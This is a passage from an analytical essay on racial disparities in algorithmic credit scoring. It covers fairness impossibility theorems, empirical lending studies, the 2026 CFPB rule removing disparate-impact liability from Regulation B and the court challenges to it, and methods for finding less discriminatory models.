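Gillis also compared a simple regression on four variables with the random forest on the full set. The random forest spread applicants' predicted risks more widely, so prices based on its predictions would vary more. The comparison changed both the variables and the algorithm, so it can't show which caused the wider spread. It also didn't measure the racial gap directly.

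She concludes that regulators should test outcomes. A regulator would run each lender's pricing formula on a set of hypothetical borrowers, then check whether similar borrowers get similar prices and whether the formula widens or narrows gaps compared with the lender's earlier method. She argues against one way of preventing discrimination and assumes that another could work.

*Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* takes the opposite position and proposes the Input Accountability Test, a statistical test of a model's inputs based on employment-discrimination case law. Both approaches are limited, because a test that examines variables one at a time can miss those that weakly predict race individually but reveal it in combination, and a test of outcomes can't show how much of a gap comes from proxying.

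### Why calibration and balance conflict

The most rigorous result in this debate is a theorem that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Applied to lending, it shows that if two groups default at different rates and prediction is imperfect, no score can be both calibrated (each score matches the actual default rate in both groups) and balanced (borrowers with the same outcome have the same average score in both groups). Chouldechova proved a closely related result in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), a study of scores that predict reoffending.

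The savings example shows the conflict. In it, low savings are more common in group B, and the group's members also have an unrecorded extra risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Model with savings only** | | |
| Default rate of people scored 5% | 4% | 8% |
| Default rate of people scored 13% | 10% | 14% |
| Average score of those who repay | 6.9% | 10.9% |
| **Model with savings and postcode** | | |
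| Average score of those who repay | 5.4% | 12.4% |
| Average score of those who default | 6.7% | 13.0% |

The savings-only model has neither property. At the same score, members of group B default more often, so the model understates their risk. Yet group B's repayers have an average score 4 points higher than group A's. The model can therefore appear to favour group B if judged only by default rates, or to disfavour it if judged only by repayers' scores.

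Adding the postcode calibrates the model, so every score is accurate for both groups. But the difference between repayers in the two groups grows from 4 points to 7.

The proof takes a few lines. Let p be a group's default rate, x the average score of its members who repay, and y the average score of those who default. If the scores are calibrated, they must average p over the whole group:

(1 − p)x + py = p.

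Rearranging gives

x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p).

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups, so the left side must also be the same. But the right side is the odds of default, which are 0.058 in group A and 0.143 in group B. The two requirements therefore contradict each other unless x is 0 and y is 1, when the division is no longer possible. That would be perfect prediction, with a score of 0% for everyone who repays and 100% for everyone who defaults.

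Under the equation, a lender could equalize the average scores of the two groups' repayers and let the defaulters' averages differ, but this would be very hard to achieve here. If the scores are calibrated, the average score of group A's repayers can't exceed the group's default rate of 5.5%. To bring the average for group B's repayers down to 5.5%, the model would have to predict defaults in group B so well that the defaulters' average score rose from 13% to about 62%.

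Chouldechova's version concerns yes-or-no decisions. In the first section's example, the lender rejected everyone with a predicted risk of 20%, and a fifth of the rejected applicants in each group would have defaulted. Rejection therefore meant the same thing in both groups. But the lender turned away 160 of the 920 people in group A who would have repaid, or 17%, and 400 of the 875 in group B, or 46%. If v is the default rate among rejected applicants, then

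share of repayers rejected = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × share of defaulters rejected.

When v is the same for both groups but p differs, at least one of the other two shares must differ too. The lender in the example also caught 80% of group B's defaulters but only 50% of the other group's, which further widened the difference among repayers.

### Disparities without proxies

The theorem's proof does not involve the model's inputs, so the theorem applies equally to a lender that uses race openly, a loan officer working from memory, and a model with no proxy effect. It therefore does not show that proxy discrimination is unavoidable.

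A disparity can also remain after a lender removes a proxy effect. In the savings example, a lender could remove the effect by giving low savings their real weight of 6 points instead of the inflated 8, predicting 6% for people with adequate savings and 12% for low savers. Group B's repayers would still have an average score of 10.4%, against 7.4% in group A, because low savings are more common in group B. The lender would also lose some accuracy, since people with adequate savings actually default at a rate of 5% and low savers at 13%.

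Calibration is connected to proxying. In this example, people with adequate savings default at 4% in group A and 8% in group B. A score based on savings alone gives them all the same number, which can't be right for both groups. The score can be calibrated within each group only if it contains information about group membership, either from race itself or from a substitute. So if race meets Prince and Schwarcz's condition, a lender can't have a score that is both calibrated by race and free of proxy effects. If race doesn't meet the condition, the score can be both, although it will still be unbalanced if default rates differ.

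### The remedies that Prince and Schwarcz propose

Prince and Schwarcz doubt that disparate-impact lawsuits would help much, because a proxy of this kind predicts the outcome. A firm can therefore point to a business need, and Prince and Schwarcz see no obvious way for a plaintiff to produce an equally useful alternative. They think firms and regulators can still act, and they look instead to rules about what data a model may use and how.

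The most drastic remedy is to list approved variables and forbid all others. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 lets health insurers vary premiums by only four factors: the number of people covered, where they live, their age and whether they smoke. California has a similar list for car insurance, to which a regulator can add. Prince and Schwarcz doubt that this would suit loans, because society is less likely to think everyone should be able to get them on similar terms. Gillis adds that a list of traditional variables would hurt people without credit histories. In 2010, 11% of American adults had no credit record and another 8.3% had one that a standard model couldn't score. Both problems were more common among Black and Hispanic people.

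A short list doesn't rule out proxying either. If savings were the only variable on the list, it would still get the inflated weight of 8 points. The regulator would have to check whether each variable looked relevant and how much of its predictive power came from its link with race.

The same problem affects another proposal, to make firms offer a plausible causal explanation for the variables their models rely on most. New York's financial regulator has applied a rule of this kind to life insurers that use outside data. Prince and Schwarcz reason that a variable with a causal link to the outcome can't be acting as a proxy. But in the example, low savings do cause defaults, and a quarter of their weight is still proxy effect. The requirement would exclude a variable like the shop in the first section, whose whole weight comes from its link with race, but it wouldn't correct a weight that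 is only partly legitimate.

Giving the model more data would help with indirect proxying, but it would give applicants somewhat less privacy and could make opaque or causal proxying more accurate. Publishing results by race, as mortgage lenders already do, would help outsiders find suspicious models.

The remaining proposal deals with the proxy effect itself. The firm includes the forbidden trait when estimating the model, so that other variables don't absorb its predictive power, and then gives every applicant the same value for that trait when making predictions. Prince and Schwarcz call this promising but warn that it might be illegal, that a firm might be tempted to misuse what it learned about the trait's predictive power, and that the firm would first have to collect data on the trait, which Regulation B mostly forbids outside mortgage lending.

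## The case that accurate risk prediction is not discrimination

Many lenders, some economists and, since 2025, the federal government hold that a racial gap in credit scores is not wrong in itself. They define discrimination as treating people differently when they are alike in what matters to the decision, which in lending is how likely they are to repay. Corbett-Davies and Goel gave a careful version of this argument in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), arguing that it is often best to treat people of similar risk similarly, using the most accurate risk estimates available. On this view, if the estimates differ by race, the cause is the applicants' circumstances, which the lender did not create.

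### Why lenders charge for risk

The first section's invented lender shows what is at stake. It had 1,300 applicants with a 5% risk of default and 700 with a 20% risk. Suppose that it makes one-year loans, that its money and staff cost 4% of each loan, and that it gets back 40 cents of every dollar lent to someone who defaults. To break even at a default risk of p, it must charge an interest rate r such that

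(1 − p)(1 + r) + 0.4p = 1.04.

The safer applicants pay a rate of 7.4% and the riskier ones pay 20%. Group A pays 9.9% on average and group B pays 13.7%, because half of group B's applicants are in the riskier category, compared with a fifth of group A's. But two applicants with the same predicted risk pay the same rate, regardless of group.

A lender that wanted to close this gap could charge everyone the same rate. It would break even at 11.3%, which is about 4 percentage points more than it would need to charge the 1,300 safer applicants, 500 of them in group B. Those applicants would have a reason to switch to any competitor that still priced by risk. If they all left, the lender would have to charge the remaining applicants 20% anyway.

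Competition is also the usual reason to expect lenders to treat minority applicants fairly without being forced to. A lender that turns away good borrowers out of prejudice loses the profit on their loans. An industry group made this argument in comments summarised in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the rule that removed disparate impact from the regulation. It said lenders have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy people and to drop policies that needlessly prevent them from doing so. The incentive is weaker for a lender with few competitors, and it doesn't stop a lender from profiting by charging some borrowers more than their risk requires.

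### Loans that fail

Defenders of risk-based lending add that a rejected applicant may be better off than an approved one who defaults. A default stays on a credit record for years, and a family that defaults on a mortgage can lose its home.

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) presents a simple model of this, using the distribution of credit scores in the Federal Reserve's sample of credit records. It assumes that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so a loan raises the score on average only if the borrower's chance of repaying is above two-thirds. The paper shows that a lender forced to approve equal shares of two groups may lend to people in the disadvantaged group whose chance of repaying is below two-thirds, and so lower that group's average score.

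In one setting of the same model, a default costs the lender four times what it earns on a repaid loan, so the lender rejects applicants whose probability of repayment is below 80%. Applicants with a probability between 67% and 80% would gain from a loan on average, although the lender would lose money on them. Concern for borrowers therefore supports some limit on risky lending, but a looser one than the lender would choose. The 75- and 150-point score changes are assumptions, and a credit score leaves out much of what a foreclosure does to a family.

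### Loan officers and automated lenders

Before automated scoring, lending decisions depended much more on loan officers' judgement. The Boston mortgage data that Gillis used come from 1990 applications, late in that period. *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Tootell and colleagues, 1996) analysed these data and found that, after controlling for finances, credit history and the property, lenders rejected Black and Hispanic applicants about 8 percentage points more often than white applicants.

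Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2022) found a much smaller gap in applications from 2018 and 2019. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* uses confidential mortgage data that include credit scores, debt-to-income ratios and recommendations from automated underwriting systems. Government-backed mortgage institutions run these systems, which do not receive the applicant's race, and a human lender makes the final decision. The recorded risk factors explained most of the racial gap in denials and left 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained.

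Bhutta and colleagues also used the recommendations to interpret the remaining gap. If the system approves white applicants more often than Black applicants who look identical in the researchers' data, it must be using other details in the file that the researchers lacked, because it never sees race. They concluded that such details account for at least some of the remaining gap, so bias by loan officers accounts for less than the full 1 to 2 points.

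This is good evidence that human prejudice now plays only a small part in mortgage denials. It is much weaker evidence about the automated systems, because the study uses their recommendations as a measure of risk and would therefore count any proxy effect in them as a legitimate difference in risk. The data also cover only people who applied, so they miss anyone a lender discouraged from applying.

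The Paycheck Protection Program, which carried almost no credit risk, provides direct evidence that automation helps. The federal government guaranteed these loans to small businesses during the pandemic, but private lenders chose which firms to serve. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues studied the loans in a 2021 working paper, later published as *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024). Among firms in the same industry and zip code with the same loan size, Black-owned firms were 12.1 percentage points more likely than others to borrow from an online "fintech" lender instead of a bank. The difference was larger in places with more anti-Black prejudice.

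Firms choose where to apply, so that comparison alone could reflect the owners' preferences. But Howell and colleagues also found that banks that automated their loan processing partway through the programme lent more to Black-owned firms afterwards. They attribute the change partly to removing biased decisions and partly to practical gains, such as handling small loans cheaply and serving a wider area. Differences in fraud or existing bank relationships could not fully explain the results.

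The banks had automated their paperwork, though, and did not need to predict who would default because the government was covering the losses. The study supports the claim that taking discretion from loan officers can help Black applicants, but it provides little evidence about whether the credit models that replace these officers are fair.

### Prices that do not reflect risk

Interest rates offer a more demanding test. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, examined mortgages for which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large government-sponsored mortgage companies, bear most of the credit risk. The companies buy loans from lenders and guarantee them against default, charging for the guarantee according to a published grid of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. Two borrowers in the same cell of the grid cost the lender the same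 in default risk, so a difference in their interest rates must have another source.

Bartlett and colleagues found that Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly more than other borrowers of equal risk, especially in neighbourhoods with a high minority share. They found the same for loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), and estimated the total cost to minority borrowers at over $450 million a year.

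Automated lenders did little better. On loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the disparities at fintech lenders were similar to those at other lenders. They were smaller only for FHA loans issued between 2009 and 2015 and for FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. The researchers' 2019 draft, also called *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, had found that fintech lenders did not discriminate in approvals. It estimated the extra cost of a first mortgage at 7.9 basis points, or 0.079 percentage points, which is about $240 a year on a $300,000 loan.

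Part of the gap in rates may have a cause other than discrimination. American borrowers can pay "points", an upfront fee, in return for a lower rate. *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (Bhutta and Hizmo, 2021) examined rates, points and fees for FHA loans. It found that minority borrowers paid higher rates but bought fewer points, and that the two differences cancelled out. Lenders offered both groups the same combinations of rates and points, but the groups chose differently, perhaps because some borrowers had less cash to spend at closing. This seriously challenges the view that higher rates on FHA loans show unequal treatment. The study did not cover loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, so the question remains open for those loans.

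If the remaining gaps are real, lenders are charging different prices to applicants of equal risk, which is unfair even on the accuracy view, since that view requires treating like applicants alike. An algorithm can set such prices as easily as a loan officer can. For example, a lender might train one model to predict default and another to predict which customers will accept a high rate without shopping around. The defence of accurate risk prediction applies only to the first model, because the second doesn't predict risk.

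### When two applicants are alike

The view depends on how one defines "alike" for two applicants. They might have the same file, the same predicted risk or the same true risk, and applicants who match on one of these can differ on another.

In the version of the savings example where half of group B lacked help from relatives, a member of group B who has both adequate savings and relatives willing to help has a true default risk of 4%. A model that uses savings and postcode predicts 8%, because those data don't distinguish this applicant from neighbours without such help. This is the best prediction anyone could make from the data, and it is correct on average for the neighbourhood, but it makes the applicant bear the consequences of other people's higher risk.

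Defenders can answer that all prediction judges individuals by what is true of a group. A missed payment raises the predicted risk of people who forgot as well as those who ran out of money, and a lender that refused to generalise could not lend at all. The answer is sound but incomplete, because American law does not accept accuracy as a defence for every generalisation. Regulation B bars a lender from considering race even when race would improve its predictions. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not require women to pay more into a pension fund than men, even though women on average live longer and collect more. The Court reasoned that the statute protected individuals, and that many women do not live as long as the average man.

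If a lender may not charge an applicant for the average risk of a racial group, it is hard to see why it should be free to recover most of that charge through a postcode. Defenders of the accuracy view can give two reasons for the difference, though neither shows that the charge is fair to the person who pays it. The practical reason is that a ban on using race is easy to obey and enforce, whereas nearly every variable is a proxy for race to some degree. The moral reason is that intent matters, and a lender who follows repayment data has no racial purpose.

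The argument also depends on whether the models are accurate. Standard credit scores have tended in tests to understate the difference in default rates between Black and white borrowers, which would mean that they do not exaggerate Black borrowers' risk on average.

### Compounding an injustice

The philosopher and legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that a prediction's accuracy is not enough to make its use fair. Her 1997 article *Is Actuarially Fair Insurance Pricing Actually Fair?* discusses insurers that refused to cover women whose partners had beaten them, or charged them more. The insurers had grounds to consider these women higher risks, since a woman in a violent relationship is more likely to be hurt again. Most people still find the practice objectionable, because the insurer treats the wrong done to a woman as a reason to disadvantage her further.

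Hellman later developed this idea into a general principle in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018). She argues that people have a moral reason not to use the effects of an earlier injustice as grounds for making its victim worse off, even if they had no part in the injustice. Other considerations can outweigh this reason, such as a heavy burden on the person who would have to act on it.

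In lending, for example, a family might have rented instead of buying because a bank refused to lend in their Black neighbourhood in 1955. If their grandchild now has no inheritance, few savings and a high card balance, a credit model may correctly predict a higher risk, and a lender that has never discriminated may charge a higher rate. Hellman's principle would give the lender a reason to hesitate, because the grandchild would be paying more as a result of the earlier discrimination.

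The common reply is that repairing historical injustice is a job for governments. A lender that charges the grandchild less must recover the money from its owners or its other customers. In the pricing example, those customers included 500 low-risk members of group B, who may have had the same family history. A government can spread the cost over all taxpayers, direct the help to people it judges to have a claim, and give them cash instead of a loan.

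This reply overstates Hellman's principle, which requires lenders to avoid adding to a harm, not to repair the original one. That distinction is clear in the case of the insurer and the beaten woman, but less clear for a loan. A lender that charges the grandchild the full cost of the risk can say that it is declining to give a subsidy, and that the injustice was complete before the grandchild applied.

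Eidelson (2021) raises a different difficulty in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*. He thinks the stronger objection to predictive sorting is that it can help keep whole groups at the bottom of society. This objection does not require lenders to trace each applicant's savings back to a wrong, which they could hardly do. It also shifts the question from what a lender owes an individual to what a society should allow its lenders to do collectively, which is naturally a matter for regulation.

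The reply about redress is a stronger objection to asking lenders to make loans at a loss than to correcting a proxy effect. The group B applicant with savings and helpful relatives has a 4% risk, so a price based on that risk would not be a subsidy.

### Pressure towards quotas

Opponents of disparate-impact liability also argue that it pushes lenders to do what the law forbids. The lender in the first section approved 80% of group A and 50% of group B, for an adverse impact ratio of 0.625. If it feared a lawsuit, it might want to raise the ratio to 0.8 without rejecting anyone it now approves.

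If the lender ignores race, it must approve the same share of the 20%-risk applicants in both groups. It reaches the target once it approves 41% of them, which means 288 additional loans and about 58 additional defaults. If it considers race and relaxes its standards only for group B, it reaches the target with 140 additional loans and 28 additional defaults, about half as many of each.

The CFPB and the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the Fair Housing Act, both call this incentive racial balancing and say that it raises constitutional problems. They cite *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions. In comments on the CFPB's rule, opponents replied that the agency had given no example of a lender doing this, and that borrowers do not compete for a fixed number of places as students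 do.

The law does not require a ratio of 0.8 either, because a lender can justify a disparity by showing a business need. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but recognized the danger of quotas. It held that a statistical imbalance is not enough and that plaintiffs must show that a particular policy caused it. But a cautious lender may want to avoid a lawsuit even if it would win, so the incentive could remain despite these limits. Neither side has offered much evidence of how large the incentive is in practice.

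One industry commenter cited the CFPB's past cases against indirect car lenders as an abuse of disparate impact. In the best known case, Ally Financial agreed in 2013 to pay $98 million over loans arranged through car dealers. Ally set a rate based on the borrower's risk and let dealers add a markup at their discretion, and the government alleged that minority borrowers paid higher markups. Critics objected that the government had inferred the borrowers' race from their names and addresses. But dealers added the markups to a price already based on risk, so a person who believes in pricing by risk has little reason to defend them.

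### From argument to federal rule

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", which made it federal policy "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible. The order directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to review pending ones, including those under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

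The CFPB proposed its changes to Regulation B that November and adopted them without amendment on 22 April 2026. They took effect on 21 July. The regulation had recognised an "effects test" since 1977, but it now states that the act does not provide for one.

The CFPB reads the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as a ban on intentional discrimination, mainly because of the statute's wording. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court gave central importance to a phrase in the Fair Housing Act that forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. An action can make a home unavailable whatever its motive, so the phrase concerns effects. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such phrase. It forbids a creditor to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race and the other listed traits.

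Another section of the Fair Housing Act, on mortgages and similar transactions, is a problem for this reading. It also lacks any language about effects, yet the Supreme Court held that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB answers that this section contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination, and that the credit statute has no equivalent. But Congress added the exemption long after it wrote the section, as the CFPB concedes in a footnote, which weakens this answer.

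Consumer groups also cited a 1976 Senate report, which said that courts could "look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and should take guidance from employment cases on disparate impact. The CFPB considers a committee report too weak a basis for adding something that the act's text leaves out. The groups also cited the act's requirement that courts consider how far a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB thinks this requirement may refer to degrees of intent. By its count, two federal appeals courts have held that the act allows disparate-impact claims, and two more have assumed so without deciding. It discounts the two holdings because neither court analysed the text closely, and the Supreme Court later vacated one of them on other grounds.

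The CFPB discussed machine learning only briefly. Opponents had warned that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The CFPB replied that disparate-impact liability might burden the developers and users of AI models, and so hinder the use of those models to expand credit. It added that the choice belonged to Congress in any case.

### Comments and remaining prohibitions

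The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, and a majority opposed the proposal. Lam, Mugge-Durum and Akinwumi (2026) analysed them in *The People of America Said No* for the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights organisation that is suing over the rule. They found that 21,755 came from a single template. They then used four language models to classify the 702 original letters of at least 250 words, and 96% of these opposed the change on disparate impact. Opponents included some industry bodies, such as the Mid-Size Bank Coalition of America. People who dislike a proposal are more likely to write in, so the 96% figure is a poor guide to public opinion. The CFPB also maintains that policy objections cannot change what a statute means.

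The rule still prohibits lenders from using neutral criteria as proxies for race if those criteria are "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" by protected characteristic. This covers redlining, but not a proxy effect that arises in training without anyone intending it, which is the more likely kind in a machine-learning model. A lender that learned of a large proxy effect and kept the variable anyway would be a harder case, because knowing about an effect is different from intending it.

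Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep imputing applicants' race to check their own results, but it declined to put this in the regulation. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a law firm's guide for lenders, advises them to continue these checks because other laws still expose them to disparate-impact claims.

The rule also limits what lenders may do voluntarily to redress past injustice. The act lets them run "special purpose credit programs" for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit, but for-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. The rule creates no public remedy to replace the private one it removes, though people who think redress is the government's job may welcome the change.

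### The court challenges

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs filed the first, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), in Washington, D.C., on 27 May. One of the plaintiffs, SolasAI, sells software that tests models for disparities. The plaintiffs argue that the rule conflicts with the statute and that the CFPB failed to deal properly with the comments.

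They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, as the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) noted with some surprise. Both sides have agreed to seek a decision without a trial. The last brief is due on 12 January 2027, so a ruling before then is unlikely.

The National Urban League, a civil-rights organisation, and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. It challenges the same rule, including its limits on special purpose credit programs and its narrower ban on discouraging people from applying. In the National Consumer Law Center's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that lending discrimination persists, citing 2023 figures that show lenders denied mortgages to applicants of colour more often than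 to white applicants with similar credit scores, incomes and loan sizes. Bhutta and colleagues' work is a reason for caution about these figures, since details missing from such data can explain part of a remaining gap.

Courts will decide for themselves what the credit statute means, because *Loper Bright* (2024) ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. A private plaintiff can therefore still bring a disparate-impact claim under the act and ask a court to disagree with the CFPB. For the same reason, the earlier Regulation B offers limited protection if the statute's text favors the opposite reading. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, where it says the conservative majority may well side with the agency.

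### Laws that still reach unintended effects

Mortgage lenders remain subject to the Fair Housing Act, which still allows disparate-impact claims under a 2015 Supreme Court decision. HUD's regulation on how to judge those claims is less certain to survive. A federal court upheld the current 2023 version in September of that year, and the losing side appealed, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule* (2026). In January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed deleting the regulation and leaving the question to the courts. In August, with the deletion still only a proposal, HUD (2026) added its rules for recipients of federal housing money to the plan and opened another 60 days of comment. Deleting the regulation would remove a federal standard for judging disparate-impact claims, but people could still bring them.

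Disparate-impact liability for credit cards, car loans and student loans now comes mainly from state law. Husch Blackwell lists California, New York and Massachusetts among the states that allow such claims. In December 2025, New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted detailed disparate-impact rules that also address automated decision tools. On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that they would keep enforcing civil-rights protections in lending and other fields (National Fair Housing Alliance, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, 2026).

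Massachusetts has already applied its law to a credit model. In July 2025 the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general, Andrea Campbell. She alleged that Earnest's use of the cohort default rate, the share of a college's former students who default on their federal loans, made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be refused or to get worse terms. She also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for such effects, and that it automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. Earnest also agreed to set up a system for testing and overseeing its models. No court ruled on the allegations.

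The cohort default rate illustrates the disagreement. It may help predict default, and a lender could adopt it without considering race, but using it means judging applicants by how other people from the same college have repaid. Under the CFPB's new rule, the variable would be unlawful only if Earnest had used it to disadvantage a protected group, while Massachusetts could object to the variable's effects.

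The European Union regulates how a model is built as well as its results. Its AI Act of 2024 classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Developers must examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent them. They must also document the system and design it so that a person can oversee it. Lenders must assess its likely effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it, and a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of its role in the decision. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Showing that a credit model is accurate would meet one of the act's requirements, but the developer would still have to examine the data for bias.

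## The case that fairer models of similar accuracy can be found

Many different models can predict default about equally well from the same data while rejecting different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. A lender who defends a racial gap as necessary for accuracy is assuming that none of these models would have a smaller gap. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that multiplicity makes the disparity of the first good model a lender finds partly a matter of choice, and that lenders should have a legal duty to look for a fairer one.

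### Equal accuracy, different approvals

Suppose the lender from the first section trains a second model on the same past loans, using the same variables. The second model relies less than the first on the age of an applicant's oldest account and more on recent missed payments.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A (of 1,000) | 800 | 700 |
| Approved in group B (of 1,000) | 500 | 600 |
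| Adverse impact ratio | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Rejected, but would have repaid: A / B | 160 / 400 | 255 / 305 |
| Approved, but defaulted: A / B | 40 / 25 | 35 / 30 |
| Total mistakes | 625 | 625 |

Each model approves 1,300 people, of whom 65 default, so the lender would earn about the same with both. A lender that compared only their accuracy would have no reason to prefer either. But the choice matters a great deal to applicants, because the second model rejects 95 fewer people in group B who would have repaid, and 95 more in group A.

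Two models of similar accuracy can differ in their racial disparities because the same number of mistakes can fall on different people. Credit variables also overlap. The age of someone's oldest account and the number of accounts both reflect experience with credit, so a decision tree that uses one may gain little from the other. Which one it uses can depend on the random number that starts the training or on which loans are in the training sample. If one variable differs more between racial groups, this chance selection affects the disparity.

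Black and colleagues treat two models as equally good when their performance on test data differs by less than a small threshold. They point out that unless a model is already the best possible predictor, others of similar accuracy will make different predictions. How much fairer the others can be is less certain. A model that makes few mistakes leaves little room to distribute them differently, though Black and colleagues think models in areas such as lending often make many.

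In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) retrained models thousands of times on public data about incomes, employment and mortgage approvals to measure how much the models vary. The gap between white people and everyone else often varied by about 20% between the highest and lowest models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. But they used samples of only 3,000 people, and they expect retrained models to differ less with the hundreds of thousands of past loans that a lender may have.

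### The less discriminatory alternative

The concept of a less discriminatory alternative comes from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a neutral practice that disadvantaged a minority group was unlawful unless business necessity justified it. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), it added that a worker could still win by showing that another test would serve the employer's interest without a similar racial effect. In a lending case, the applicant first shows a disparate impact, the lender then offers a business justification, and the applicant can respond by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the lender's interest.

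A rejected applicant would struggle to find a fairer model, having neither the lender's data nor the means to train rival models. Developers already compare many models to find the most accurate, and could record each one's disparity with little extra work. Black and colleagues would therefore let a lender justify its model as necessary only if it had made a reasonable effort to find a fairer one. The lender would need to obtain or estimate applicants' race, test for disparities before and after launch, and document why it stopped searching. Courts would expect more effort where the disparity was larger.

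Existing law gives this proposal some support. Before *Albemarle*, a federal appeals court had required employers to show there were "no acceptable alternative policies or practices", and the Supreme Court did not expressly reject that approach. But regulators have mostly avoided placing the burden on the defendant. In 1994 the Federal Reserve proposed wording for credit scoring that suggested the defendant would bear this burden, then withdrew it the next year after commenters objected. HUD's 2013 housing rule left the burden with the plaintiff, so that neither side would have to prove a negative.

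A more recent objection is that choosing a model for its racial effects is itself racial discrimination, especially since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions. Black and colleagues reply that a lender comparing finished models makes no decision about any individual based on race. They concede that training a model to equalise approval rates may raise legal concerns.

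Most of the pressure to search for fairer models has come from regulators. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors, and found that lenders worried more about federal examinations than lawsuits. One lender's lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". The interviews took place before the 2026 federal rule removed disparate impact from Regulation B, so lenders may now search less, even where courts or state laws still allow disparate impact claims.

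### Searching by changing the variables

The most common method in those interviews was drop-one analysis. The lender removes one variable, retrains the model, records its accuracy and disparity, and repeats this for each of the other variables. A model with 30 variables has 30 such alternatives, but it has 435 that omit two variables and over a billion if any combination is allowed. Dropping one variable also does little to reduce disparity when the others contain the same information about race. One engineer called the method "old school" and said it no longer worked.

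A lender can also replace a variable with a better measure of the same thing. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) gives the example of gross income, which understates what many elderly applicants can afford because some of their income is tax-free. Adjusting for tax would help those applicants and could improve the prediction.

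Wider searches also change the model's settings, such as how many questions each decision tree can contain. Some lenders in the interviews train thousands of candidate models and, among those performing within 1% or 2% of the best, choose the one with the smallest disparity. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing families of models first, because this takes less computing than fine-tuning a single type.

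All these searches need data on race, which is often imputed, but only to compare finished models. Many lenders give the data to a separate team so that the developers never see it. One engineer said that developers were told to change a model but could not see the analysis that explained why. Another lender lets its developers check a model's disparity with an automatic tool but limits the number of checks. Its lawyers feared that after 150 rounds of adjustment, the developers would in effect be using race to build the model.

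### Putting fairness into the training

The remaining search methods use race during training. One of them, reweighting, changes how much each past loan counts. In the savings example, 5.5% of group A and 12.5% of group B defaulted. A lender could make both rates 9% in the training data by counting each defaulter in group A as 1.64 people and each defaulter in group B as 0.72, and adjusting the weights of repayers slightly. If the lender keeps the postcode, which identifies the group in that example, a flexible model trained on the reweighted loans predicts the following.

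| | True risk | Prediction after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, adequate savings | 4% | 6.6% |
| Group A, low savings | 10% | 15.9% |
| Group B, adequate savings | 8% | 5.7% |
| Group B, low savings | 14% | 10.1% |

The gap between the groups' average predictions falls from 7 points to about 0.1. But the model still relies heavily on the postcode, which has become a proxy in the opposite direction. The model now treats an address in group B's area as a sign of lower risk, and it greatly overestimates the risk of low savers in group A.

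Another method adds a penalty for disparity to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces:

loss = average squared prediction error + k × (gap in average predictions)².

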